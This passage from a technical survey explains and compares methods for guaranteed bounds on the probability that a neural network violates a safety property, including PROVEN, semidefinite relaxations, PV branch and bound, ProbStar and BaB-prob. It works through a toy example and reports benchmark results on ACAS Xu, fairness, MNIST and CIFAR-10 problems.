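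However, the linear bounds hold only on a bounded region, and this formula does not account for truncation. Weng and colleagues state their Gaussian formula as an approximate equality and limit each pixel's standard deviation to ε/3. They justify this with the three-sigma rule, under which 99.7% of the distribution lies within the region.

That percentage is correct for one pixel. The linear bounds require all pixels to stay within ε at the same time, and for 784 independent pixels the probability of this is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.12, so about 88% of the noisy images fall outside the region where the bounds are proven. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the probability of staying inside is about 0.0002.

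With the excluded probability included, the strict bound is

p ≤ Φ(−m/σ) + P(X lies outside R).

The same correction must be subtracted from the lower bound on p. At three standard deviations, the correction for an MNIST image is 0.88, which makes the upper bound nearly useless. Assuming less noise for the same region reduces it. If ε is 5.5 standard deviations instead of three, the correction falls to about 0.00003, and the same linear bounds give a strict result, but for noise with a little over half the standard deviation. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras choose a ball that holds 99.7% of the joint distribution, which reduces the correction to 0.003.

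Another way to fix the formula is to change the noise model. Weng and colleagues state that all possible inputs must lie within the region, which suggests a Gaussian cut off at the region's edges. For such noise, the uncorrected formula is a valid upper bound whenever m ≥ 0, because restricting a Gaussian to a box centred on its mean never makes a large deviation of a weighted sum more likely. This follows from an inequality that Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967. The published Gaussian results are therefore guaranteed bounds for cut-off noise, but not for ordinary Gaussian noise.

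### Bounds from a mean and a covariance

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use a different relaxation and assume less about the input. Their method needs only the mean μ and covariance Σ of the n inputs, which may be dependent and unbounded.

It starts with a confidence ellipsoid, a region that contains the input with probability at least q:

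(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − q).

The left-hand side measures the squared distance from the mean in units of standard deviations. Its expected value is n for every distribution with this mean and covariance, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds n/(1 − q) with probability at most 1 − q. If the input is known to be Gaussian, we can replace n/(1 − q) with a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, which gives a much smaller ellipsoid.

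The next step is to enclose the ellipsoid's image under the network. If this image lies in the safe set, then p ≤ 1 − q, as for any region proved safe. The best bound comes from the largest q for which the proof succeeds. For a fixed q, one can also look for the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the image. This ellipsoid contains the output with probability at least q.

To enclose the image, Fazlyab and colleagues describe each ReLU by quadratic constraints. The equation y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the three conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = zy. For every pair of neurons i and j in a layer, they add

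(yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ),

which holds because the ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. This constraint links neurons that the linear relaxation treats separately. The method then looks for weights such that the weighted sum of all constraints, together with the equation of the input ellipsoid, implies that the output lies in a given ellipsoid. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Any solution is a proof, but a safe network may have no proof of this form.

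The bound would be loose even if the image were exact, because the method counts everything outside the ellipsoid as a possible violation, including inputs on the harmless side. In the running example, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1/3 each. The ellipsoid is a disc, and even for q = 0 its radius is 0.82, so it contains violating inputs such as (0.8, 0) and the method gives no bound. If the inputs were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the largest disc without violations would have radius 1/2 and probability 0.31. This would give the bound p ≤ 0.69, while the true value would be about 0.27.

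The loss grows with the number of inputs. For 784 independent pixels with equal variance and q = 0.99, the ellipsoid extends 280 standard deviations from the mean in every direction, or about 30 if the noise is Gaussian. PROVEN's Gaussian formula for p ≤ 0.01 requires only that f_L stay positive up to 2.3 standard deviations from the mean in the direction in which it decreases fastest, plus the correction for inputs that fall outside the region.

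Fazlyab and colleagues tested their method on random networks with two Gaussian inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. They plotted the computed 95% output ellipsoids with 10,000 sampled outputs. A year later, Anderson and Sojoudi remarked that tests on such small networks left it unclear whether the method would scale.

Later experiments by Wang and Tsiotras suggest that it doesn't. On a computer with 64 GB of memory, the semidefinite method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network. On two sets of competition benchmarks, with 5 and 30 inputs, it exceeded the two-minute limit on every problem. One reason is that the method constrains pairs of neurons, and a single layer of 1,024 neurons has 523,776 pairs. The method finished on toy networks with 5 or 16 inputs, but it proved none of the 49 true statements there, while PROVEN proved nine.

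## Guaranteed bounds by splitting the input space

A linear relaxation is tighter on a small region than on a large one, and fewer neurons are unstable on the small region. Branch and bound therefore cuts the input space into boxes and bounds the output on each box separately.

### The scheme on the running example

The method sorts boxes into three groups: safe, violating and undecided. It starts with one undecided box, the whole input space, and then repeats four steps:

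1. Take the undecided box with the most probability mass.
2. Cut it into smaller boxes.
3. Compute output bounds on each of them.
4. Move a box to the safe group if its lower bound is at least 0, and to the violating group if its upper bound is below 0. Otherwise leave it undecided.

If the safe boxes have total mass S and the violating boxes have total mass V, then the probability p of a violation satisfies V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S. The gap between the two bounds is the mass of the undecided boxes, so deciding the heaviest box narrows the gap most.

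In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the violation probability is p = 0.3125. We split the input square into its four quadrants. On the two left-hand quadrants, interval bounds place f in [0, 1], so half of the probability mass is safe. On the two right-hand quadrants, they place f in [−2, 1], which includes both safe and unsafe values. The bounds therefore guarantee that p lies in [0, 1/2].

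We next cut each right-hand quadrant into four boxes of mass 1/16. On the two boxes where x₁ and |x₂| are both at least 1/2, interval bounds place f in [−3/2, 0]. The value 0 occurs only at a corner, which has probability zero, so both boxes count as violating and p lies in [1/8, 1/2]. Linear bounds also settle the two boxes with x₁ ≥ 1/2 and |x₂| ≤ 1/2, where interval bounds give only [−3/2, 1/2]. Both preactivations are nonnegative there, so f is exactly 1 − 2x₁, which is negative except on one edge. With linear bounds, p therefore lies in [1/4, 1/2].

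Four boxes remain undecided. Two of them, where x₁ and |x₂| are at most 1/2, are safe, but their linear lower bound is −1/4. Cutting all four into quarters gives the interval [0.281, 0.375], and one more round gives [0.297, 0.336]. No single linear bound could bring the upper limit below 1/2.

### From logic solvers to bound propagation

FairSquare, an early tool of this kind, checks whether decision-making programs, including small neural networks, treat two groups of people alike. In *Quantifying Program Bias*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) write the program and the event of interest as one logical formula. They then use an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a formula, to find non-overlapping boxes one at a time, each containing only points that satisfy the formula. The total probability mass of the boxes is a lower bound on the probability of the event, and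 the same search on the negated formula gives an upper bound.

A fairness condition usually involves several probabilities. In one example, a program hires applicants who attended a top-five college or have enough experience relative to their college's rank. The condition requires a minority's hiring rate to exceed 0.9 times that of everyone else. FairSquare bounds each probability in the ratio of these two rates, and therefore the ratio, until one of the ratio's bounds crosses 0.9. It disproved the condition for the original program and proved it for a version that gave experience five times the weight.

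An outside party can also check the bound, as *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) points out, by confirming that each box lies in the required region and adding up the boxes' probability masses. The same holds for any method that returns its boxes.

SpaceScanner (Converse et al., 2020) uses polytopes (regions with flat but possibly slanted sides) instead of boxes. Boetius and colleagues describe it as using concolic execution, which runs a program on one concrete input and records the conditions under which other inputs would take the same path. For a ReLU network, each path corresponds to one of its linear pieces, so the method needs no relaxation, but the calculation takes a lot of computing time because of the number of pieces and their slanted sides.

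ProVe_SLR returned to boxes and replaced the solver with linear bounds. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) introduced it for uniform inputs and ran it on a graphics processor, which checks many boxes at once. ProVe_SLR is meant to compute the exact violation probability, so it must go through every box, whereas a worst-case verifier can stop at the first counterexample. On continuous inputs, it cannot compute the exact probability when the boundary between safe and violating inputs is slanted. In the running example, some boxes always straddle the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, however small they are, so the result is exact only up to some finest resolution.

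### The PV algorithm

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes bounds instead of exact probabilities. Its algorithm, PV, tightens the bounds V and 1 − S until they show whether the condition holds. A user can stop it at any time and still have valid bounds. Like FairSquare, PV can also handle conditions that combine several probabilities.

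PV selects a whole batch of boxes at a time, those with the most mass, and bounds the output on all of them with CROWN. It then prunes the decided boxes, which means that it adds their mass to S or V and never looks at them again. It splits the others, and the cut depends on the type of input:

- It halves a bounded continuous input.
- It cuts an input that is unbounded in both directions at 0. If the remaining range starts at a value a ≥ 0 and has no upper end, the next cut is at 2a or at 1, whichever is larger.
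- It treats integers like continuous inputs and rounds the ends of the two parts to whole numbers.
- For a categorical input, such as marital status, it separates one category from all the others.

The rule for unbounded inputs removes the need for a separate truncation step. For a standard Gaussian input, the cuts fall at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the mass beyond 8 is less than 10⁻¹⁵. The outermost box may never be decided, in which case its mass remains in the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

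PV also has to choose which input to cut. By default, it tries a cut in every dimension, computes fast interval bounds on the resulting halves, and keeps the cut that produces the best bound. Always cutting the longest side of the box can waste cuts on inputs that hardly affect the output. Of 18 fairness problems from the FairSquare paper, PV solved all within 15 minutes using the default rule, but only eight when it always cut the longest side. With interval bounds in place of CROWN, it solved 14.

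PV must be able to compute the probability mass of a box under the input distribution. It can do this for independent inputs, mixtures and Bayesian networks (models that build a joint distribution from conditional ones). For correlated Gaussian inputs, PV uses the extra first layer mentioned in the first section. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ = AAᵀ, this layer computes Ax + μ, where the components of x are independent standard Gaussians. PV then splits the space of x.

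### What the guarantee requires

The soundness proof extends the first section's argument from one region to many. The boxes do not overlap, so their probability masses can be added. V is therefore at most p and S is at most 1 − p after every step, as long as the output bounds are valid.

To establish completeness, Boetius and colleagues prove that both bounds converge to the true probability under three conditions: the output bounds converge to each other as a box shrinks to a point, the splitting rule eventually splits every dimension, and every box with positive probability mass is eventually selected. Selecting the boxes with the most mass satisfies the last condition. Interval bounds are well known to satisfy the first, but CROWN needed a separate proof because its bounds can be looser on a smaller box. For example, CROWN bounds a ReLU from below by 0 on [−3, 2], but by its input z on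 the smaller interval [−1, 2], where z can be as low as −1.

The theorem does not cover two kinds of problem. In the first, f equals 0 on a region with positive mass, where slightly loose bounds may never determine the sign. In the second, the probability equals the threshold. If the requirement in the running example were p ≤ 5/16, PV's bounds would approach 5/16 from both sides forever. A tiny change to the requirement avoids both cases.

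The theorem also doesn't cover PV's default splitting rule, because that rule may go indefinitely without splitting a dimension. Cutting the longest side at every tenth split restores completeness. This variant also solved all 18 fairness problems, though it took slightly longer.

PV does not account for rounding errors in the output bounds and box masses, which leaves a gap in its soundness claim. In single precision, each addition can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a sum of a million masses could in theory be off by 6%, although most of the errors cancel. In double precision, the limit for the same sum is about 10⁻¹⁰, which matters only for very small violation probabilities. An error in an output bound is potentially worse, because it can put a whole box in the wrong group. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which could be added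 to PV.

### Run times

The fairness problems from the FairSquare paper involve networks with one or two hidden neurons. FairSquare solved 14 of the 18 within 15 minutes, with a median time of 44 seconds. PV solved the same 14 with a median time of 4 seconds, and each of the other four in under a minute.

For larger networks, most papers use ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise crewless aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs that score the possible manoeuvres. Converse and colleagues used SpaceScanner to compute how likely one of these networks is to choose each manoeuvre when two of the inputs vary slightly around a reference point. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes per problem on average. PV brought the upper and lower bounds within 0.1 percentage points of each other in 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds and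 a maximum of 209. PV ran on a four-core desktop processor from 2013, while SpaceScanner used 46 threads of a newer server processor. The PV tests used different reference points because the original ones came from unpublished data, but this is unlikely to explain a speedup of nearly 100 times.

Problems in which all five inputs vary take much longer. The next table gives the probabilities that the network violates property φ₂ when the inputs are uniformly distributed. This property covers situations where the other aircraft is distant and slow. The network violates it when "clear of conflict" gets the highest score (the network chooses the advisory with the lowest score).

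| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | Time for ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

PV gives useful bounds long before ProVe_SLR finishes, but it converges slowly. For two harder properties from the same benchmark, the bounds after an hour were 0 to 30.45% and 0 to 15.23%.

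### Growth with the number of inputs

The bounds converge slowly because of the geometry of the boundary between safe and violating inputs. Suppose this boundary is a surface in n dimensions and the boxes near it have side h. About 1/hⁿ⁻¹ boxes touch the surface, each with a mass proportional to hⁿ, so the undecided mass, which is the gap between the bounds, is proportional to h. Making the gap ten times smaller requires 10ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, which is 10 times as many for two inputs, 10,000 for five and 100 million for nine.

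For five inputs, this formula predicts that 360 times as much computing time will shrink the gap by a factor of about 4.4. Between 10 seconds and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.4 on N₄,₃, 5.5 on N₅,₈ and 16 on N₄,₉. The formula underestimates the improvement if the boundary depends on only some of the inputs, because a good splitting rule can then avoid splitting the others.

The amount of probability mass near the boundary also affects the running time. On one of the fairness problems, PV needed 56 seconds with unbounded inputs, which allowed impossible values such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, PV timed out after 15 minutes. They attribute this to an intricate part of the boundary that has much more mass near it under the restricted distribution.

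The MiniACSIncome benchmark, built from US census data, is designed to measure the effect of input dimension. Its networks use one to eight variables to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task is to check whether the networks predict a high income about as often for women as for men when the inputs follow a Bayesian network fitted to the data. All the variables are discrete, so one could also check this by trying every combination of values.

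| Variables | Combinations of values | PV run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over 1 hour |

Trying every combination was faster than PV for up to three variables. From four to seven variables, the number of combinations grew about 800-fold, but PV's run time grew only sixfold because PV can handle large groups of people at once. PV exceeded the time limit when the eighth variable, age, was added.

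With four variables, PV took about as long for a layer of 10,000 neurons as for a layer of ten. This is limited evidence that network size matters little, because the large networks predicted income no better than the small ones and may have had equally simple boundaries. Still, the number of boxes depends on the shape of the boundary in input space and only indirectly on the number of neurons. Methods such as ProbStar and BaB-prob, the algorithm of Wang and Tsiotras, split on neuron activations instead.

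### Choosing the cuts from samples

Halving cuts a box through the middle, regardless of where the boundary is. In the running example, part of the boundary is the line x₁ = 1/2, which happens to coincide with a cut. If the line were at x₁ = 0.47 instead, it would take many cuts, producing ever thinner boxes, to get close to it.

Li and colleagues' method, presented at the UAI conference in August 2026, uses random samples to find better cuts. It takes the undecided box with the most mass, runs the network on points inside it, and measures how far each output is from violating the property. If it finds both safe and violating points, it draws more and keeps mainly those close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is x₁ below 0.47?". Each question is a cut, so the leaves of the tree are boxes, which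 the paper calls probabilistic hulls. The method favours cuts that separate high from low outputs, and it prefers to cut long sides.

CROWN then checks every leaf. The samples influence only where the cuts fall, so unlucky samples cost time but cannot make the bounds false.

Li and colleagues tested the method with Gaussian inputs on nine ACAS Xu networks and on two networks that land a simulated rocket. The rocket networks each have nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the two properties require them to correct a tilt to the right or left. The table gives the ranges over all networks and properties, with parallel computation.

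| Benchmark | Gap, hulls | Time, hulls | Gap, ProbStar | Time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.015–0.076 | 47–386 s | 0.046–0.120 | 145–747 s |
| Rocket lander | 0.079–0.652 | 13–34 s | 0.357–0.832 | 117–225 s |

The hulls gave the smaller gap between bounds in every case. For the first ACAS Xu network, they gave a violation probability between 0 and 0.015, while ProbStar gave 0.003 to 0.066. Both intervals are guaranteed, so combining them puts the probability between 0.003 and 0.015. The results are much weaker on the rocket lander, where up to 65% of the probability remained undecided, which is too much for any safety claim.

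The large gaps are partly due to the stopping rule. In these experiments, the method stopped splitting once every undecided box had a probability mass of at most 10⁻⁵ on ACAS Xu, or 10⁻³ on the rocket lander. This rule limits the mass of each undecided box but not their total mass, which is the gap. The largest ACAS Xu gap, 0.076, must consist of at least 7,600 undecided boxes.

The choice of cuts matters more with nine inputs than with five. When Li and colleagues always cut the longest side instead of using their own rule, the average gap rose from 0.034 to 0.065 on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and from 0.25 to 0.92 on the rocket lander, which has nine.

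### Why a branch-and-bound baseline timed out

Li and colleagues also ran a basic branch-and-bound method, which they attribute to Boetius and colleagues. It did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. PV averaged 21 seconds, but the experiments differ in almost every respect, so the two results may not conflict.

| | PV, small perturbations | PV, property φ₂ | Baseline of Li and colleagues |
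|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that vary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Input distribution | uniform | uniform | Gaussian |
| Dimension to cut | best of trial cuts | best of trial cuts | longest side |
| Stops when | gap is at most 0.001 | time is up | every undecided box has mass at most 10⁻⁵ |
| Result | 21 s on average | gap of 0.005–0.052 after 60 s | unfinished after 2 h |

The 21-second figure comes from problems with two varying inputs, which are far easier. On φ₂, PV had no target to reach, so it could not time out. The baseline must also have had valid bounds after two hours, but the paper doesn't report them. It does report the baseline's gaps in a second experiment, on tanh networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu. The baseline finished on two of the nine networks within 30 minutes and had gaps of 0.04 to 0.23 on the other seven.

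Cutting the longest side is a weaker rule than PV's, but it explains at most part of the difference. When Li and colleagues used it in place of their own rule in their program, runs took only about 280 seconds on average. The property, distribution and stopping rule were apparently the same too, so the implementation is the most likely cause. Their program cuts a box into up to 32 parts at once and checks them together. The baseline cuts a box in two. It also ran on a graphics processor, but the paper doesn't state how many boxes it checked at a time. Each level of splitting can have up to 100,000 boxes with a mass above 10⁻⁵, and checking them one by one at 20 milliseconds each would take more than half an hour per level.

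The timeouts are therefore poor evidence against PV. Eight of the nine networks also appear in PV's experiments on φ₂. On all eight, PV had a smaller gap after 60 seconds on an old processor than the hulls had at the end of their runs on a modern graphics card. This doesn't prove that PV is faster, because a Gaussian may put more mass near the boundary than a uniform distribution does. The papers also define the violation differently. Li and colleagues describe it as "clear of conflict" having the lowest score, not the highest. Both papers report violation probabilities below 9% on these networks, which suggests that they computed the same thing, but someone would have to run both programs on the same problem to show which is faster.

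## Guaranteed bounds by splitting on neuron activations

The boundary between safe and violating inputs is often slanted, and boxes can only approximate it. In a ReLU network, the slanted parts come from the neurons, so another approach is to split the input space where neurons switch on or off.

### One linear function per activation pattern

A ReLU neuron is on if its preactivation is at least 0 and off otherwise. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on. Under a fixed pattern, the first layer's outputs are affine functions of the input. The second layer's preactivations are weighted sums of these outputs, so they are affine too, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the network's output. The conditions that define the pattern are therefore linear inequalities in the input. The inputs that satisfy them form a polytope, and f is affine on it.

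The running example has two neurons and four patterns. The diagonals of the input square separate them, so each has probability 1/4.

| Neuron x₁ + x₂ | Neuron x₁ − x₂ | f | Violation if | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 − 2x₁ | x₁ > 1/2 | 3/16 |
| on | off | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 1/16 |
| off | on | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 1 | 1/16 |
| off | off | 1 | never | 0 |

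The last column adds up to 5/16, the exact answer.

A network with k neurons has 2ᵏ conceivable activation patterns, but most of them never occur if the network has few inputs. Each neuron in the first layer switches at a hyperplane, and 50 hyperplanes divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so at most that many of the layer's 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns can occur. If the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, all of its patterns can occur.

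### Probabilistic stars

The probabilistic star, or ProbStar, is a data structure from 2023 that carries these polytopes and their probabilities through the network. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines it by a centre c, a generator matrix V, linear constraints Cα ≤ d, and a Gaussian distribution for the vector of coefficients α. The star consists of all points

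x = c + Vα with Cα ≤ d,

and its probability is P(Cα ≤ d). In the simplest case, α is the random input itself, so c = 0 and V is the identity matrix. The constraints then set a lower and an upper limit for each input, which truncates the Gaussian. The calculation has four steps:

1. An affine layer Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and the generator matrix to WV. The constraints stay the same.
2. For each unstable neuron, the algorithm splits the star in two. One part gets the extra constraint that the preactivation is at least 0. The other gets the constraint that it is negative, and the neuron's entries in c and V become 0.
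3. At the output, the algorithm adds the condition for a violation to the constraints of each star and drops the stars that become empty.
4. The violation probability is the sum of the probabilities of the remaining stars.

In the running example, the star for "on, off" has centre 1 and generator matrix (−1, −1) at the output, so its output is 1 − α₁ − α₂. Step 3 adds the constraint α₁ + α₂ > 1, which leaves a triangle with probability 1/16 under the uniform distribution.

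All the constraints, whichever layer they come from, refer to α and therefore to the original input. Two stars that differ in the state of some neuron cover disjoint sets of inputs, so step 4 counts no input twice. Using stars also means the steps require little computation. *NNV* (2020), a paper on an earlier verifier, points out that affine maps and intersections with half-spaces are easier to compute for stars than for polyhedra.

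The method requires piecewise linear activation functions. A tanh network has no linear pieces to enumerate, so Li and colleagues could not use ProbStar as a baseline in their tanh experiments.

### The probability of a polytope

Step 4 needs the Gaussian probability of a polytope. This probability has a closed form for a box with independent inputs or for a single slanted constraint. With several slanted constraints it generally has none, because the range they allow for one coefficient depends on the values of the others.

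Tran writes the star's distribution as a multivariate normal law under linear restrictions. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, developed a simulation method for this problem, and the matching formula suggests that ProbStar uses it or something similar. The method draws each coordinate in turn from a normal distribution truncated to the range that the constraints still allow. The sample's weight is the product of the probabilities of these ranges, and the average weight is an unbiased estimate of the polytope's probability. To reduce the variation between weights, the method shifts the means of the sampling distributions and corrects the weights for the shift. It chooses the shift that minimizes the largest possible weight.

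The result is still an estimate. According to the manual for Botev's software, *Truncated Multivariate Student & Normal Toolbox* (2016), the main function estimates the probability from a Monte Carlo sample of a chosen size. So when ProbStar's developers call a result exact, they can only mean that the sets are exact.

### Discarding unlikely stars

*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that implements ProbStar and can discard a star if its probability falls below a threshold at some layer, which avoids all later splits of that star. A discarded star may contain violations, so its probability belongs in the upper bound on the violation probability but not in the lower bound.

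The first tests of ProbStar, in 2023, used the ACAS Xu networks and the rocket lander. For StarV, Tran and colleagues ran 90 queries on ACAS Xu networks that violate properties φ₂, φ₃ or φ₄. The full set took about 24 hours on 16 processor cores, and each query took between 5 seconds and 2 hours. Properties φ₃ and φ₄ forbid the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. The table shows three queries, each with and without a threshold.

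| Network and property | Threshold | Output stars | Violation probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆, φ₂ | none | 376,352 | 0.00000907 | 1,287 s |
| N₁,₆, φ₂ | 10⁻⁵ | 4,874 | 0.00000388 to 0.0538 | 228 s |
| N₁,₇, φ₃ | none | 500 | 0.98657 | 7.5 s |
| N₁,₇, φ₃ | 10⁻⁵ | 190 | 0.98497 to 0.98531 | 6.6 s |
| N₁,₉, φ₄ | none | 471 | 0.98924 | 7.2 s |
| N₁,₉, φ₄ | 10⁻⁵ | 142 | 0.98924 | 5.4 s |

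On N₁,₆, the threshold made the calculation more than five times as fast but gave an upper bound almost 6,000 times the value from the full calculation. The discarded probability must come from more than 5,000 stars, each below 10⁻⁵. On the smaller problems, discarding stars saved little time, partly because the tool has to estimate the probability of every intermediate star to decide whether to keep it. A higher threshold can leave much more undecided. ProbStar was using a threshold of 10⁻³ when it left 83% undecided in the rocket lander tests of Li and colleagues.

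These violation probabilities count only inputs within the limits of the truncated Gaussian. For φ₂ and φ₃, the limits contain a probability of 0.98657, or 0.9973⁵, which suggests that they lie three standard deviations from the mean for each of the five inputs. If the real noise is unbounded, the excluded 0.0134 must be added to the upper bound, and Tran and colleagues report this wider range separately. On N₁,₆, the excluded probability is about 1,500 times the computed violation probability, so for unbounded noise the calculation proves little more than p ≤ 0.0134.

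Tran and colleagues also ran N₁,₆ on 10 million random inputs and found four violations, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. If the "exact" value of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ were correct, there should have been about 90, and a count as low as four would be practically impossible. The exact value is a sum over 80,621 stars with an average probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, so small errors in the individual estimates could explain the difference. Alternatively, the samples may have come from a slightly different distribution.

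The results for N₁,₇ include a false bound. According to the full calculation and all 10 million samples, every input within the limits violates φ₃, so the correct value is 0.98657. With the threshold, the upper bound is 0.98531, which is below the correct value. Either the estimates were off or the tool did not count all of the discarded probability as undecided.

These problems also cast doubt on the ProbStar bounds that Li and colleagues report. They ran ProbStar on N₁,₆ and φ₂ and got a lower bound of 0.0028 on the violation probability, which would mean at least about 28,000 violations in 10 million samples. The two papers may have used different Gaussians. If they used the same one, ProbStar's lower bound is false, and one can't combine it with the upper bound from the hulls to conclude that the probability is between 0.003 and 0.015.

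### Splitting only some of the neurons

ProbStar splits every unstable neuron it encounters, unless it discards the star. BaB-prob, which Wang and Tsiotras published in September 2025, splits neurons one at a time and bounds the others above and below with linear functions. It stops once it has determined whether the probability of safety reaches a required threshold η.

A branch is a set of inputs on which certain neurons are on and certain others are off. Linear bound propagation gives two linear functions f_L ≤ f ≤ f_U that hold on the branch, and likewise a lower and an upper linear function for each preactivation. The probability that an input lies in the branch and violates the property is then

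- at least the probability that f_U < 0, the lower function of every "on" neuron is at least 0, and the upper function of every "off" neuron is negative;
- at most the probability that f_L < 0, the upper function of every "on" neuron is at least 0, and the lower function of every "off" neuron is negative.

The lower bound counts only inputs that certainly belong to the branch and certainly violate the property, while the upper bound counts all inputs that might. The linear functions for one layer are valid only where the constraints on earlier layers hold, so Wang and Tsiotras prove the bounds layer by layer. The first layer's preactivations are exactly linear, so the conditions on them are correct. An input that passes the strict conditions up to one layer satisfies the constraints on those layers, so the linear functions for the next layer are valid at that input.

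In the running example, the relaxation without splits gave 1/4 ≤ p ≤ 1. Suppose BaB-prob splits on x₁ + x₂. In both branches, the neuron x₁ − x₂ is still unstable with range [−2, 2], and its lower line still has slope 1.

| Branch | f_L | f_U | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −(3x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 − 2x₁ | 7/32 | 5/12 |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0 | −(x₁ − x₂)/2 | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 1/16 | 1/4 |

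The sums put p between 0.281 and 0.667. If the question is whether p is at most 0.7, BaB-prob can stop here. Otherwise it selects the branch with the larger gap between its bounds and splits the other neuron there. After splitting both branches, it has the four exact pieces from the start of this section.

The same reasoning proves completeness. A network has finitely many neurons, so after finitely many splits no branch contains an unstable neuron. No relaxation is then needed, and the lower and upper bounds of every branch coincide. BaB-prob therefore finishes even if the probability exactly equals the threshold, whereas PV, the box-splitting algorithm, may run forever in that case. However, there can be up to 2ᵏ branches, and the proof assumes that the program can compute the probability of each branch exactly.

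### Which neuron to split

If earlier neurons are still unstable, the linear functions may not determine the sign of a later neuron's preactivation for every input. When the later neuron is split, inputs for which the sign is undetermined may count towards the upper bounds of both new branches and towards neither lower bound. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such inputs the neuron's uncertainty level and use it in two rules.

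The first, BaB-prob-ordered, always splits an unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All neurons in earlier layers are already fixed, so its preactivation is exactly linear and its uncertainty level is 0. But the rule ignores how much the neuron affects the output. This matters in convolutional networks, where one layer may have tens of thousands of neurons.

The other rule, BaB+BaBSR-prob, ranks the neurons with BaBSR, a score from worst-case verification that estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on f. It then splits the highest-ranked neuron with an uncertainty level of at most 0.01. This rule needed up to 100 times fewer splits than the ordered rule on convolutional networks, but the ordered rule usually needed fewer on fully connected networks.

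### Success rates and the number of inputs

Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions with PV and with PROVEN, which uses a single relaxation. The inputs had Gaussian noise, and each method had two minutes to decide whether the network scored the correct class above one rival class with probability at least 0.95. The next table gives the percentage of problems each method decided. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows use 30 images per network, and the other rows come from the benchmarks of the 2025 verification competition.

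| Network or benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | Ordered | BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70.00 | 33.33 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 784 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 100 | 86.67 |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 56.67 | 20.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.33 | 0 | 13.33 | 33.33 |
| safenlp (text classification) | 30 | 35.32 | 41.50 | 99.07 | 99.79 |
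| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0 | 91.67 | 100 | 100 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.00 | 100 | 95.00 | 81.67 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.22 | 92.47 | 48.39 | 47.85 |

BaB-prob did much better than PV on problems with 30 or more inputs in this table, while PV was clearly better on ACAS Xu. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces only 32 boxes, each half as wide in every direction, which can make many of the 300 neurons stable at once. Splitting on a neuron directly fixes only that neuron. For an MNIST image, halving every pixel's range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and halving just one pixel's range changes very little. The number of neuron splits depends on how many neurons are unstable and how much they affect the output. The number of inputs isn't decisive on its own, since BaB-prob solved every cersyve problem with at most five inputs.

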